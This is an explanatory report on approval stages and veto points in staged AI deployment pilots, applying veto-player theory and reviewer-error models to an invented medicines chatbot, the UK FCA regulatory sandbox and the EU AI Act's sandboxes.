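# Approval Stages and Veto Points in Staged Deployment Pilots for Frontier AI

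## What approval stages and veto points are, and what adding one does

Staged deployment is the release of a product in steps, each of which allows more users, more uses or more autonomy than the last. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them) can reach the public this way, with a supervised test first, then access for a few approved users, then general release. Between steps, somebody usually has to agree that the project may continue. That might be a regulator, a company's board, a minister, a business partner, an ethics committee or an outside evaluator. Political scientists and economists studied such sequences of approvals long before there were AI systems to approve, and they disagreed about how much harm or good adding another approval does.

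### One pilot and its vocabulary

Suppose a company builds a chatbot on a frontier model to answer patients' questions about their medicines. For the first three months, fifty volunteers at one hospital use it, and a pharmacist reads every answer before the patient sees it. Then two thousand patients at four hospitals use it, with pharmacists checking a sample of answers afterwards. Finally, anyone can download it. The rules that follow are also invented.

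The law in this example lets only a licensed pharmacist advise on doses, so the company applies to the health regulator's regulatory sandbox. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which a regulator supervises the testing of a new product, sometimes with rules relaxed. The regulator grants the company a waiver, which is an agreement not to apply a particular rule to a particular pilot for a set time. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), a manual for regulators, describes the usual process. A firm applies and agrees terms with the regulator, covering the period, who does what, which data to collect and how the test ends. The firm then runs the test and reports on it, and the regulator evaluates the results and decides how the firm will leave the sandbox.

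Waivers are typical of sandboxes but not essential to them. In 2004 the central bank of the Philippines relaxed its usual rules so that two telephone companies could pilot mobile money, and it issued formal guidelines five years later. France's data protection authority, by contrast, runs a sandbox that gives participants advice but waives none of their legal duties.

An approval stage is a point where a project needs a named body's approval to continue. The chatbot project has five. Before the first volunteer logs on, the regulator must admit the company to the sandbox and the hospital's ethics committee must agree to the study. Before the test widens, the regulator must approve the expansion, and so must the company's safety board, whose consent the company's written rules require. Finally, the regulator must approve general release.

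A veto point is any point at which a body can stop the project, whether before or after a step. Every approval stage is a veto point, but some veto points involve no approval. The firm that supplies the underlying model never signs off on the chatbot, yet its contract allows it to cut off access if it judges the use dangerous. This is a formal veto, a power to stop the project that rests on a law, a contract or a company's written rules. The health minister has no formal veto, but if she asks the developer to wait, it probably will, because the hospitals that buy its products depend on her ministry for money. She has a de facto veto, a power to stop the project that has no rule behind it and works because the developer expects refusing to be worse for it than complying.

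De facto vetoes are hard to count because nobody publishes a list of them. An outsider usually learns of one only when somebody uses it, and may never learn of it if the developer gives way before anyone asks.

Six facts about a pilot make it possible to set it beside another one. For the chatbot they might come out like this.

| Part of the six-part count | The invented chatbot |
|---|---|
| Approvals to start | 2: regulator, ethics committee |
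| Approvals to widen or release | 3: regulator (widening), company safety board (widening), regulator (release) |
| Who can stop it | Formal: regulator, ethics committee, safety board, model supplier. De facto: minister |
| Deadline and silence rule | Regulator: 30 days, silence means refusal. Others: none |
| Appeal | To a court against the regulator; none against the others |
| Outcome | Widened in month seven; not released |

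A body that decides twice counts as two approvals because it has two chances to refuse. A committee counts as one approval however many members vote. Advice doesn't count as an approval, so if a patients' panel writes an opinion that the regulator must read but may ignore, the panel adds nothing to the first two rows. The panel might still belong in the third row if the company would never dare to proceed against its opinion.

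The silence rule determines what happens if the approving body does not answer by the deadline: deemed approval, deemed refusal, or no consequence. People tend to quote the deadline and forget the silence rule. If silence has no consequence, a developer that gets no answer within a 30-day deadline still has neither an approval nor a refusal when it passes.

### Places in a chain

The idea of a veto point comes from Immergut (1990). *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* studies why some European governments brought doctors under public health insurance and others failed. As late as 1929, Sweden, France and Switzerland only subsidised voluntary insurance funds. By 1970, France had compulsory insurance and controls on doctors' fees. Sweden had gone further and put every hospital doctor on a salary. Switzerland had tried many times to pass national insurance and failed. Elite private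 doctors objected in all three countries.

Swedish doctors lost the most, even though they were the scarcest of the three groups and well over 90% of them belonged to the medical association. In 1959 Sweden had 1,120 inhabitants per doctor, compared with 940 in France and 710 in Switzerland. By the usual measures, then, Swiss doctors were not the strongest lobby. Immergut also found no political victory by doctors that was linked to a strike.

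The three countries differed in their chains of decisions. A Swedish cabinet with a disciplined majority in both houses could settle a matter, and nobody later in the chain could overturn it. French cabinets of the Fourth Republic had no stable majority, so opponents could block bills in parliament. In Switzerland, opponents could force a referendum on a law that parliament had already passed. On this account, veto points belong to political systems, and a group has power when it has access to the people who decide at one. For example, a pharmacists' association that strongly opposes the chatbot has no veto over it, but may have a sympathetic contact on the ethics committee.

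The political scientist George Tsebelis shifted attention from the points where a decision can be blocked to the actors who can block it. Tsebelis (1995), *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement a policy decision requires. He claims that the status quo gets harder to change as veto players become more numerous, as their positions lie further apart, and as each becomes more united internally. A count of approvals captures only the first of these factors. If the regulator and the safety board want the same things, they will block the same projects, so requiring the board's consent as well adds little obstacle.

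*Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) adds the agenda setter, the player who makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal to the others. The agenda setter picks the proposal it likes best among those the others would accept. In the chatbot pilot, the company is the agenda setter if it drafts the test plan and the regulator can only approve or reject it. If the regulator publishes standard terms, the regulator gains the advantage instead. The advantage shrinks as the range of plans everyone would accept narrows, and it disappears if there is no such plan.

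Tsebelis declines to say whether a stable status quo is good or bad, since that depends on whether you like the status quo. In a staged deployment, release changes the status quo. Before release, the public does not have the system, and every required approval protects that state. Afterward the public has it, and if withdrawing it requires the agreement of several bodies, their vetoes protect the deployment. So it matters whether a regulator can suspend a product alone or has to persuade a minister and a court first, and a count of the approvals before release does not include this information.

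There is also evidence that the same veto points are more effective in some places than in others. *Veto Points Revisited* (2021) compares health reforms in Slovakia (2002–2004) and Hungary (2006–2008). The Slovak opposition had more opportunities to block reform, but the Slovak government still passed its radical changes. The paper argues that an opposition can use veto points well only where relations among parties, and between parties and voters, are stable. This finding concerns party politics, whereas AI pilots mostly run through agencies and firms, but there too the effect of a formal veto depends on whether its holder is able and willing to use it.

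### Multiplying the approvals

Suppose a project needs approval from $n$ bodies, each of which approves with probability $p$. Suppose also that their decisions are independent, meaning that one body's decision gives no clue to another's. The project then passes with probability $p^n$. If five bodies each approve nine projects in ten, together they stop about four in ten, because $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$.

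Adding an approval multiplies a project's overall chance of approval by the new body's own $p$. A sixth body at 0.9 lowers that chance from 0.59 to 0.53, while a sixth body at 0.5 lowers it to 0.30. One body at 0.5 reduces the chance about as much as six or seven bodies at 0.9, which is one reason the number of approvals alone is a poor guide to a project's chances. To have a 90% chance of getting through five gates, a project needs nearly a 98% chance at each.

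This calculation became famous through a public works programme in Oakland, California. The US Economic Development Administration funded an aircraft hangar and a terminal to create permanent jobs for minority workers. *The EDA in Oakland* recounts that the money was available, local people seemed supportive and there was little conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened. The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky traced the failure to the ordinary difficulty of reaching a great many agreements and then keeping them. A long chain of agreements can easily fail even when everybody is nearly certain to agree. If a programme needs seventy agreements, each with probability $p = 0.99$, it gets through with probability 0.49. At $p = 0.95$, the probability is under 3%.

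Governments do complete programmes, so something in the Pressman–Wildavsky model must be wrong. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, calls this a paradox, because under the model the success of any federal programme needs explaining. In an earlier reply, Bowen relaxed the assumption that each approval is a single independent draw, since a refused project can try again. If a body approves with probability 0.9 and the developer gets two independent tries, the chance of passing that gate is $1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99$. The chance of passing five such gates is $0.99^5 = 0.95$, compared with 0.59 without retries.

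Besides persisting, an applicant can bundle several clearances into one decision, or cut the project down so that fewer bodies have a say in it. It can also create a bandwagon effect by going first to the body whose approval will influence the others. If the first approval has a probability of 0.9 and each of the remaining four then has a probability of 0.98, the project passes 83% of the time.

The optimistic version is believable only to the extent that the second attempt is a fresh one. If the company sends the same file to the same official, who disliked it for a reason, the official will refuse again. A retry helps when the company has changed the product or when the first refusal was partly accidental (a missing form, a bad week). Alexander re-examined the original model in light of Bowen's reply and concluded that its "proof" depended on its assumptions and computations, and that the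 probabilities had no empirical basis. This criticism applies equally to the 0.9s used here. They only illustrate how the stages combine, so 0.59 is not a forecast for a real pilot.

Approvals are also not independent because reviewers often read the same evidence. Suppose the regulator, the ethics committee and the safety board all rely on one test report that the company wrote. If the report is reassuring, they will all be reassured, and if it shows the chatbot doubling a dose of warfarin, they will all say no. In the extreme case where the report determines every decision, a project that needs five approvals, each with probability 0.9, gets all five with probability 0.9. The long chain is therefore less of an obstacle than it looks, which is good for the developer but less good for the public, as the next calculation shows.

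### Two ways to be wrong

Some projects ought to fail, so a refusal is not always a loss. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) starts from the fact that anyone who judges projects will sometimes block good ones and pass bad ones. How often an organisation makes each error depends on how good its reviewers are and how it combines their verdicts. It blocks more good projects if every reviewer must approve, and passes more bad ones if a single approval is enough.

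For the general case, let $n$ reviewers look at a project, and let it go ahead if at least $k$ of them approve. If each approves with probability $p$, then Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the probability that the project goes ahead as

$$h(k, n, p) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

This is the chance of getting $k$ or more heads from $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. When $k = n$, it reduces to $p^n$. The formula has to be applied twice, once with the reviewers' pass rate for safe systems and once with their rate for unsafe ones. For example, reviewers might each pass 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones.

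| Rule | Safe systems passed | Unsafe systems passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 30% |
| Three, all must agree | 72.9% | 2.7% |
| Three, two must agree | 97.2% | 21.6% |
| Three, any one suffices | 99.9% | 65.7% |

Requiring all three reviewers to agree cuts unsafe releases to less than a tenth of what one reviewer would allow, but it also blocks more than a quarter of the safe systems. A majority rule among the three allows fewer unsafe releases and blocks fewer safe systems than a single reviewer would, yet real approval chains nearly always require everyone to agree.

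Which rule is best depends on how many of the systems are safe and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 900 of a thousand systems are safe, unanimity releases about 656 safe systems and 2.7 unsafe ones, while majority rule releases about 875 and 21.6. Moving from majority rule to unanimity therefore gives up roughly 219 safe releases to prevent about 19 unsafe ones. That is a good trade if an unsafe release does more than about 12 times as much harm as a safe release does good. If it does more than about 243 times as much harm, even unanimity does more harm than good, and it would be better to release none of the systems or to find better reviewers. People could argue about the ratio for a medicines chatbot, but it could plausibly be far above 243 for a model that might help someone attack a power grid. In that case, the rule for combining votes is a less urgent problem than each reviewer's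 30% chance of approving an unsafe system.

Sah and Stiglitz also test whether a second approval is worth requiring by asking what you would do if two reviewers disagreed. If you would release the system on a split verdict, the first reviewer's yes is enough, and requiring a second is a mistake. If you would hold the system back, the second review is worth requiring. It is more valuable when many of the projects under review are bad, and when bad projects do a lot of damage.

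If the shared test report determines all three verdicts, the three reviewers pass 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones under any of these rules, just as one reviewer would. If the report determines the verdicts half the time and the reviewers judge independently the other half, unanimity passes about 81% of safe systems and 16% of unsafe ones, compared with 2.7% of unsafe ones when the reviewers always judge independently. Three approvals based on the same evidence give much less protection than three separate investigations, so a body that runs its own tests adds more than one that reads the developer's.

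The model leaves things out, as its inventors partly acknowledge. Reviewers pass on only a yes or a no, without their reasons. Their error rates stay the same however many colleagues they have, although a reviewer who knows that two others will look may well look less carefully. Sah and Stiglitz show that, in a simple version with fixed information, reviewers have no reason to vote against their own evidence as long as each passes at least half of the good projects and at most half of the bad ones (with one of the two inequalities strict). The numbers above meet that condition, but the result covers only strategic voting, not reviewers who put in less effort.

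The model's larger omission is motive. It assumes that everyone wants the same thing and that some of them misjudge. The basic idea in the veto-player literature, as Ganghof (2003) puts it, is that an actor with veto power will use it to further her own interests, which need not involve any misjudgement. For example, a model supplier that is about to launch a rival medicines chatbot could cut off the company's access even if it judged the risk correctly. Extra reviewers can correct errors of judgement, at least when they are independent, but they can't overcome a self-interested refusal, because under unanimity one refusal is enough to block approval. An appeal might overcome it, which is why the count has a row for appeals.

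### In sequence or in parallel

Three 30-day reviews take 90 days in sequence and 30 days in parallel. How the reviews are scheduled affects the waiting time and the amount of work, but it doesn't affect which systems pass if the reviewers decide independently and all must approve.

Sah and Stiglitz find that if a project loses value with each review in the sequence, it loses the least under a committee that reviews everything at once and the most under a hierarchy, where each level waits for the one below. They note that a delayed project loses more when a competitor may act first.

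Sequential review takes less work than parallel review because it stops at the first refusal. With the same reviewers as before, a safe system goes through 2.71 reviews on average and an unsafe one through 1.39, while a parallel process always requires three. A regulator short of qualified staff may have good reason to prefer sequential review, even if the developer hates it.

However, staged deployment limits how many approvals can run in parallel. In the chatbot pilot, the test on fifty volunteers is meant to produce evidence for the decision about the two thousand, so nobody can sensibly approve the widening before that test has run. The regulator and the ethics committee can still consider the start at the same time, as can the regulator and the safety board with the widening. If each approval takes 30 days, all five take 150 days in a row and at least 90 days with the best arrangement,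 not counting the tests themselves. Every retry after a refusal adds another 30 days, so using retries to solve the multiplication problem makes the pilot take longer. Deadlines can cap the wait, though they may also change the decisions, as the study of drug review suggests.

### What drug trials measure

Medicine has the best-known staged release system, with decades of measured pass rates. Phase I tests whether a candidate drug is safe to give to people and at what dose, phase II looks for signs that it works, and phase III tests whether it works in a large trial. The company then applies to the regulator for permission to sell it. BIO, an American biotechnology trade association, found that between 2011 and 2020 about 52% of candidates moved on from phase I, 29% from phase II and 58% from phase III, and that regulators approved about 91% of applications. At those rates, roughly 8% of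 candidates entering phase I would be approved.

This differs from $p^n$ with four strict approvers because a phase is mainly an experiment, and most drugs that drop out do so because they helped patients too little or harmed them. If phase II were removed, most of the 71% that now stop there would fail in phase III instead, after many more patients had taken them. By contrast, removing an approval that a body withholds for its own reasons might let through a project that would have done well.

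The decision on the finished application most resembles a veto, and 91% of applications pass it. The veto could still have a strong effect, because companies know roughly what the regulator wants and do not apply with drugs they expect it to refuse. Some candidates also stop for reasons unrelated to the trial, such as a company deciding that the market is too small.

The chatbot's last row has the same problem. "Widened in month seven; not released" could mean that the regulator refused to approve the release, that a call from the minister stopped it, or that the pharmacists checking a sample of answers found the chatbot telling people to take twice the correct dose.

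## The UK financial regulator's sandbox: one regulator, two approvals

In June 2016 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, opened the world's first regulatory sandbox to applications. A firm in the sandbox offers a new product to a small number of real customers for about six months while an FCA case officer follows the test. The FCA makes every formal decision itself, so the approval chain is about as short as it can be. The FCA has published figures on the sandbox from the beginning, but the best-known figure is easy to misread.

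### Admission and authorisation

To enter the sandbox, a firm must submit a testing plan and meet five criteria. Its product must fall within UK financial services, be genuinely new and benefit consumers, and the firm must be ready to test and need the FCA's support. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, the sandbox team aims to screen each application within two to three weeks, and a panel of senior decision makers then aims to review those that pass within eight to 12 weeks. There is no consequence if the FCA misses either target. The FCA has no appeal process for rejected applicants.

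A start-up admitted to the sandbox still needs the FCA's authorisation before it can offer customers a regulated service, such as lending or investment advice. The FCA states in its 2022 guide for applicants that the sandbox "is not a regulatory exempt space". The start-up makes a second application, to a different part of the FCA, for a restricted authorisation. This lets it do only what the testing plan sets out, often with a cap on the number or type of customers.

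The sandbox panel assesses whether the product is new and useful and whether the firm needs help with it, while authorisation requires the firm to show that it is competent and financially sound. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes firms that wanted to underwrite insurance during their tests. Many could not meet the requirements for becoming an insurer, and the alternative was to sell policies that an established insurer underwrote. The FCA no longer accepts tests of insurance underwriting.

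A refusal also has more serious consequences at the second approval than at the first. A firm that the panel rejects can still apply for ordinary authorisation and launch without the sandbox, so the panel can block the test but not the product. A firm that is refused authorisation cannot lawfully carry on the regulated activity, in the sandbox or outside it, but it can take the refusal to a tribunal under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000.

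Most of the waiting also comes from the second approval. An earlier version of the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* gave six to 12 months as the expected time for a restricted authorisation. The FCA now says only that the time depends on the quality of the application. If the old range still holds, a start-up needs roughly 14 to 21 months from its first application to the end of a six-month test. A bank that already holds the right permissions needs nine or ten months.

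After the test, the firm has three months to submit a final report. A firm with a restricted authorisation then applies for a "variation of permission" to remove the restrictions. This requires a third decision from the same regulator, on whether the firm can enter the wider market. The FCA reported in 2017 that most firms with a restricted authorisation had gone on to get a full one.

The testing plans can specify who checks what. In most of the early tests of automated financial advice, a qualified human adviser reviewed the algorithm's output. One firm sent customers their automated report immediately but told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. Another firm promised to sell people's houses within 90 days or lend them 95% of the value interest-free, and the FCA made it hold extra capital in case the houses didn't sell. Every firm also needs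 an exit plan to close the test at any point without leaving customers stranded. One firm used its plan because too few customers had signed up.

### Vetoes outside the regulator

Nine of the first 50 firms the FCA accepted were unable to test. Some could not secure the partnership agreements they needed. Banks also refused accounts to several sandbox firms, especially those working with payments, electronic money or distributed ledgers (the shared databases behind cryptocurrencies). The FCA complained of "what appear to be blanket refusals" and of banks applying their own criteria inconsistently.

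A firm without a bank account may be unable to meet the conditions for authorisation. A bank with no role in the sandbox could therefore prevent the FCA's second approval by refusing the firm an account, even when the FCA had given the first approval and wanted the test to happen. No rule gives banks a say over sandbox tests, so this is a de facto veto. It is also hard to appeal against, because the bank declined a customer without making any decision about the pilot itself.

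### Who the 90% left out

The FCA (2026) released the following numbers of applications and acceptances in answer to a freedom of information request. The percentages follow from them.

| Period | Applied | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cohort (2016) | 69 | 24 | 35% |
| Second cohort (2017) | 77 | 31 | 40% |
| All seven cohorts (2016–2021) | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
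| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

In 2017 the FCA gave the total accepted for the first two cohorts as 50 rather than 55, perhaps because the newer figures double-count firms that moved from one cohort to the next. Of those 50, 41 had tested or were testing.

In a well-known claim about the first cohort, the FCA wrote that around 90% of the firms that completed testing were continuing toward a wider market launch. It also wrote that 75% of the firms it had accepted completed testing, which would be 18 of the 24. Ninety per cent of 18 is about 16, so about two-thirds of the accepted firms, and just under a quarter of the 69 applicants, were on their way to market. Some of the 16 may not have launched, since "continuing toward" a launch can mean many things.

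The six missing firms had probably never started. When the FCA announced the cohort in *Financial Conduct Authority unveils successful sandbox firms on the second anniversary* (2016), it listed 18 firms that would begin testing shortly and moved six others to the second cohort because they were not ready. If these are the same 18, every test that began in the first cohort also finished. That is a good record, but it also means that the 90% figure excludes the firms that had the most trouble getting ready.

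The ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox* (2020) omits the qualification about completed tests and credits the programme with 90% of "Firms in Cohort 1" progressing to market launch.

Even the two-thirds figure cannot show that the sandbox helped. Suppose that 20 of the 69 applicants would have launched anyway, and that the FCA's panel recognised 16 of them and included them in the 24 it accepted. Two-thirds of the accepted firms would then launch, against four of the 45 rejected ones, even if the sandbox had no effect. This is selection bias, and the FCA's criteria make it likely because they favour firms with a finished product and a team. Survival figures have the same weakness. Chatenay (2021), in *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox have collapsed*, reports research by the news site AltFi that found 22% of sandbox firms had gone out of business. Whether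 that is high depends on what share of similar firms outside the sandbox closed.

For the latest year, the published counts stop at acceptance, so nobody can repeat even the FCA's own calculation. They do show that the chance of admission can change a lot while the number of firms accepted barely changes. Applications nearly tripled between 2024/25 and 2025/26, while acceptances fell from 16 to 14 (a few cases may still have been pending). The FCA's *Theme 4*, a page of performance data, attributes the lower rate to higher volumes and to firms using other support routes. The most common grounds for refusal were that the firm didn't need support (59%) and that the product wasn't genuinely innovative (58%), so the low acceptance rate doesn't show that the FCA found the products dangerous.

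### What investors paid for

The best evidence on whether the sandbox has any effect is about fundraising. In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) collected data on the capital that UK financial technology firms raised between 2014 and mid-2019. Of the 118 sandbox firms in the first five cohorts, 56 had usable records and were not part of large or listed companies.

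The main comparison uses the fact that firms entered at different dates. It sets each firm that had entered against firms that had not yet entered but later would, so both sides consist of firms that the FCA eventually chose. In simplified form, the equation is

$$y_{f,t} = \beta\,\text{post}_{f,t} + \theta_f + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{f,t}.$$

Here $y_{f,t}$ is the logarithm of one plus the capital that firm $f$ raised in quarter $t$, and $\text{post}_{f,t}$ switches from 0 to 1 when the firm enters the sandbox. The term $\theta_f$ accounts for everything about the firm that stays constant, $\tau_t$ for whatever affected all firms in that quarter, and $\varepsilon_{f,t}$ is what remains unexplained. The coefficient $\beta$ is the change in fundraising after entry, beyond any change at firms that had not yet entered.

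Cornelli and colleagues estimate that entering the sandbox increased the capital firms raised by about 15%, or roughly $700,000 at the average deal size. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points from an average of 6.1%, an increase of about half. The estimate was again about 15% when they matched 54 sandbox firms to 158 firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, business status and the sex of the chief executive.

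I'd be wrong to treat those two comparisons as equally strong.

Matching firms on age or location cannot account for the quality of their ideas, which is what the FCA's panel judges. The comparison with later entrants handles this better, because those firms passed the same panel. But the FCA admits firms when they are ready to test, and a firm that has just become ready to test may also have just become ready to raise money. Cornelli and colleagues found no sign that entrants were pulling ahead before they entered, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

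The 15% estimate also depends partly on an arbitrary choice of unit. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and the logarithm of one plus the amount raised is sensitive to the unit when most amounts are zero. Going from nothing to $5 million increases this logarithm by 1.8 if amounts are measured in millions of dollars and by 15.4 if they are measured in dollars. Statistical models that handle zeros better also gave a positive effect, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the percentage.

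If entry does bring in money, investors might be responding to the news that the FCA chose the firm, to the case officer's help with the rules, or to the test results. Fundraising rose in the first quarter after entry, before a six-month test could have produced a final report, and Cornelli and colleagues conclude that admission works as a certificate of quality. They also found a smaller effect at firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance, as one would expect if part of the benefit is regulatory advice. But their estimates peak in the third quarter, when a six-month test could have ended, so the results may also have contributed. Authorisation, the second approval, could also matter, because firms told the FCA that investors were reluctant to back companies without it, and many start-ups obtained it around the time of the test.

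A later version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), adds that sandbox firms were more likely to survive than comparable firms and patented more. The patents are weak evidence that the sandbox had an effect, since the FCA picks firms for being innovative. The most direct evidence for the value of testing itself comes from the FCA, which reports that around a third of the firms that tested in the first cohort significantly changed their business model before launch because of what they had learned. This figure has no comparison group, but a certificate alone would not have led firms to make those changes.

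### The AI programmes of 2025 and 2026

AI products can go through the ordinary sandbox, and some have reached customers that way. The FCA's *Innovation Insights*, a review of 2025, describes Count Finance, which tested fully automated financial advice in the live market. Bourn AI used generative AI and other techniques to assess small businesses for credit, and the test helped it move towards live operations.

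In 2025 the FCA added two programmes for AI. One of them, the Supercharged Sandbox, gives firms data sets, Nvidia computing power and AI software. It received 132 applications and supported 23 firms. Participants are still experimenting, so the FCA approves their access to these tools but does not give them permission to release anything.

AI Live Testing is for firms with a mature prototype that they expect to deploy soon. They get support from the FCA and Advai, a London company that specialises in testing AI systems. The first cohort joined in October 2025, and Financial Planning Today's *FCA selects more firms for AI live testing* names seven members, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Applications for the second cohort closed on 24 March 2026, and the FCA had announced eight firms by 21 April, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*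 (Jones, 2026) reports that these firms are testing AI for uses such as helping people choose investments, explaining credit scores and detecting money laundering.

The large banks in these cohorts are already authorised to serve the public. A place in AI Live Testing gives them advice and supervision, and a bank that doesn't get one keeps its existing permissions. The programme therefore requires approval for entry but adds no separate approval for release, and it gives the FCA much less control over an established bank than the ordinary sandbox does over a start-up.

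It is not yet clear how much of this has reached customers. The second cohort's tests are expected to finish at the end of 2026 (The Paypers, *FCA selects second cohort for AI Live Testing programme*, 2026). The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027 (FCA, *FS25/5*, 2025).

### The six-part count

The count of two approvals applies to a start-up that needs a restricted authorisation in the ordinary sandbox. The initial screening and the panel's review count as one approval because both are steps in deciding a single application.

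| Part of the six-part count | The FCA's Regulatory Sandbox |
|---|---|
| Approvals to start | 2: FCA (admission), FCA (restricted authorisation). Only 1 for a firm that already has authorisation |
| Approvals to widen or release | 1: FCA (removal of the restrictions). None for a firm that already has full authorisation |
| Who can stop it | Formal: FCA. De facto: banks that refuse an account, partners that refuse an agreement |
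| Deadline and silence rule | Admission: aims of 2–3 weeks, then 8–12 weeks; silence has no consequence. Authorisation: formerly 6–12 months by the FCA's guidance; no deemed approval |
| Appeal | None against refused admission; to a tribunal against refused authorisation |
| Outcome | First cohort: 69 applied, 24 accepted, about 18 finished testing, about 16 moving towards launch. 2025/26: 142 applied, 14 accepted, launches not published |

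## The EU AI Act's sandboxes and real-world tests

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires every member state to open a sandbox for AI, whereas the FCA opened its sandbox by choice. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, lending or policing, and systems that belong to products EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Before releasing a high-risk system, its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) can take it through a sandbox, test it on the public outside one, or do neither. Either kind of test needs an authority's approval, but for most of the listed uses the release doesn't.

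### The timetable after July 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, reports in its *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the amendment entered into force on 27 July. The amendment moved three relevant deadlines.

| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Every member state has a working sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
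| Requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

These dates leave sandboxes little time to help providers prepare. If a sandbox opens on the last permitted day and takes three months to decide on an application, it will admit its first provider on 2 November 2027, a month before the requirements for listed uses begin.

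A provider also has a reason to skip the sandbox and launch early. If it lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the requirements apply, it can keep selling the same model of system without new certification until it significantly changes the design.

The common rules for sandboxes were late too. Article 58 requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to set them in an implementing act, a detailed regulation made under the main law. The Commission took comments on a draft until 13 January 2026 (European Commission, *Regulatory Sandboxes*). The draft made participation free for small firms and let authorities recover costs from larger ones (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*). The EU's data protection supervisor was still commenting on a draft on 6 March (EDPS, 2026), and the Commission had not adopted the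 act by 1 April (European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, 2026). In July the Omnibus added a requirement that the act also set out how data protection authorities take part.

The adopted Omnibus provides that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act, "may" establish a sandbox for the whole Union, but it gives no date. The law firm CMS, writing about the earlier proposal, described one that the Office would run from 2028.

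### A recruitment tool in the sandbox

Suppose a start-up builds a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The tool runs on a general-purpose model (one that can do many tasks, like the models behind chatbots) licensed from a frontier developer. The tool is high-risk because recruitment is one of the uses listed in the Act.

National authorities supervise the ranking tool because the start-up licensed the model from another company. If the frontier developer had built the tool itself, only the AI Office would supervise it, and the tool could go into the Office's sandbox if there were one. The Omnibus makes some exceptions, including for regulated products and critical infrastructure, which national authorities supervise even when the same company built the model.

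The start-up applies to the national competent authority, which its country has chosen to run the sandbox. The European Commission's *Article 58* requires the selection criteria to be transparent and fair. It also requires the implementing act to make authorities tell applicants their decision within three months, so the deadline's force depends on that act. The article contains no rule that counts an authority's silence as approval or refusal. As with the FCA, a refusal keeps the start-up out of the sandbox but does not keep its product off the market.

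After admission, the start-up and the authority agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the tests, the safeguards and the time limit. If the start-up wants to rank real candidates for real jobs, the two must also agree on specific terms for that. The Omnibus puts those terms into the sandbox plan, so the start-up doesn't have to negotiate a separate document.

Because the tool processes personal data, the national authority must then involve the data protection authority in the supervision. It must also involve a sector regulator if the system falls within that regulator's remit. Article 57 gives neither of them a vote on admission, but both keep their powers under their own laws. A data protection authority can order a company to stop processing personal data, which is a formal veto over a tool that does nothing else.

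An equality body has less power and can't stop anything itself. Article 77 lets it obtain documents about the tool through the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products once they are on sale. If the documents don't show whether the tool discriminates unlawfully, the equality body can ask that authority to organise a technical test.

The competent authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the test, or the start-up's participation, if testing reveals a significant risk that cannot be effectively mitigated. It must then inform the AI Office.

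The AI Act gives a developer a reason to involve more bodies than it usually would. If the start-up keeps to its plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities may not fine it for breaching the AI Act. The same immunity covers another law only if the authority responsible for that law took an active part in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance. Having a data protection authority help supervise the ranking tool therefore gives the start-up immunity from data protection fines, though it also gives that authority a veto. The start-up remains liable to anyone the test harms.

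### The exit report and the release

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the start-up tested and the results. On request, it also supplies written proof of the activities that the start-up completed successfully. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 57 requires the bodies that later assess the system to take these documents "positively into account" and use them to speed up their assessments "to a reasonable extent". These bodies do not have to accept the findings, and can still decide that the system breaks the law even if the report is favourable.

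Following a harmonised standard protects a provider more than supervised testing in a sandbox does, because it creates a presumption of conformity and sandbox testing does not. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the reference to the standard, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the requirements it covers, unless they can show otherwise.

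The next step is the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. For the ranking tool, the start-up does this itself by examining its own documentation, then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. This procedure, called internal control, applies to seven of the Act's eight groups of listed uses. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that the Act here follows older product safety law, which relies on standards and assessment procedures instead of authorisation by a public authority.

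So in this example there is no pre-release approval that the exit report could help to win. The report becomes useful later, if the market surveillance authority asks questions.

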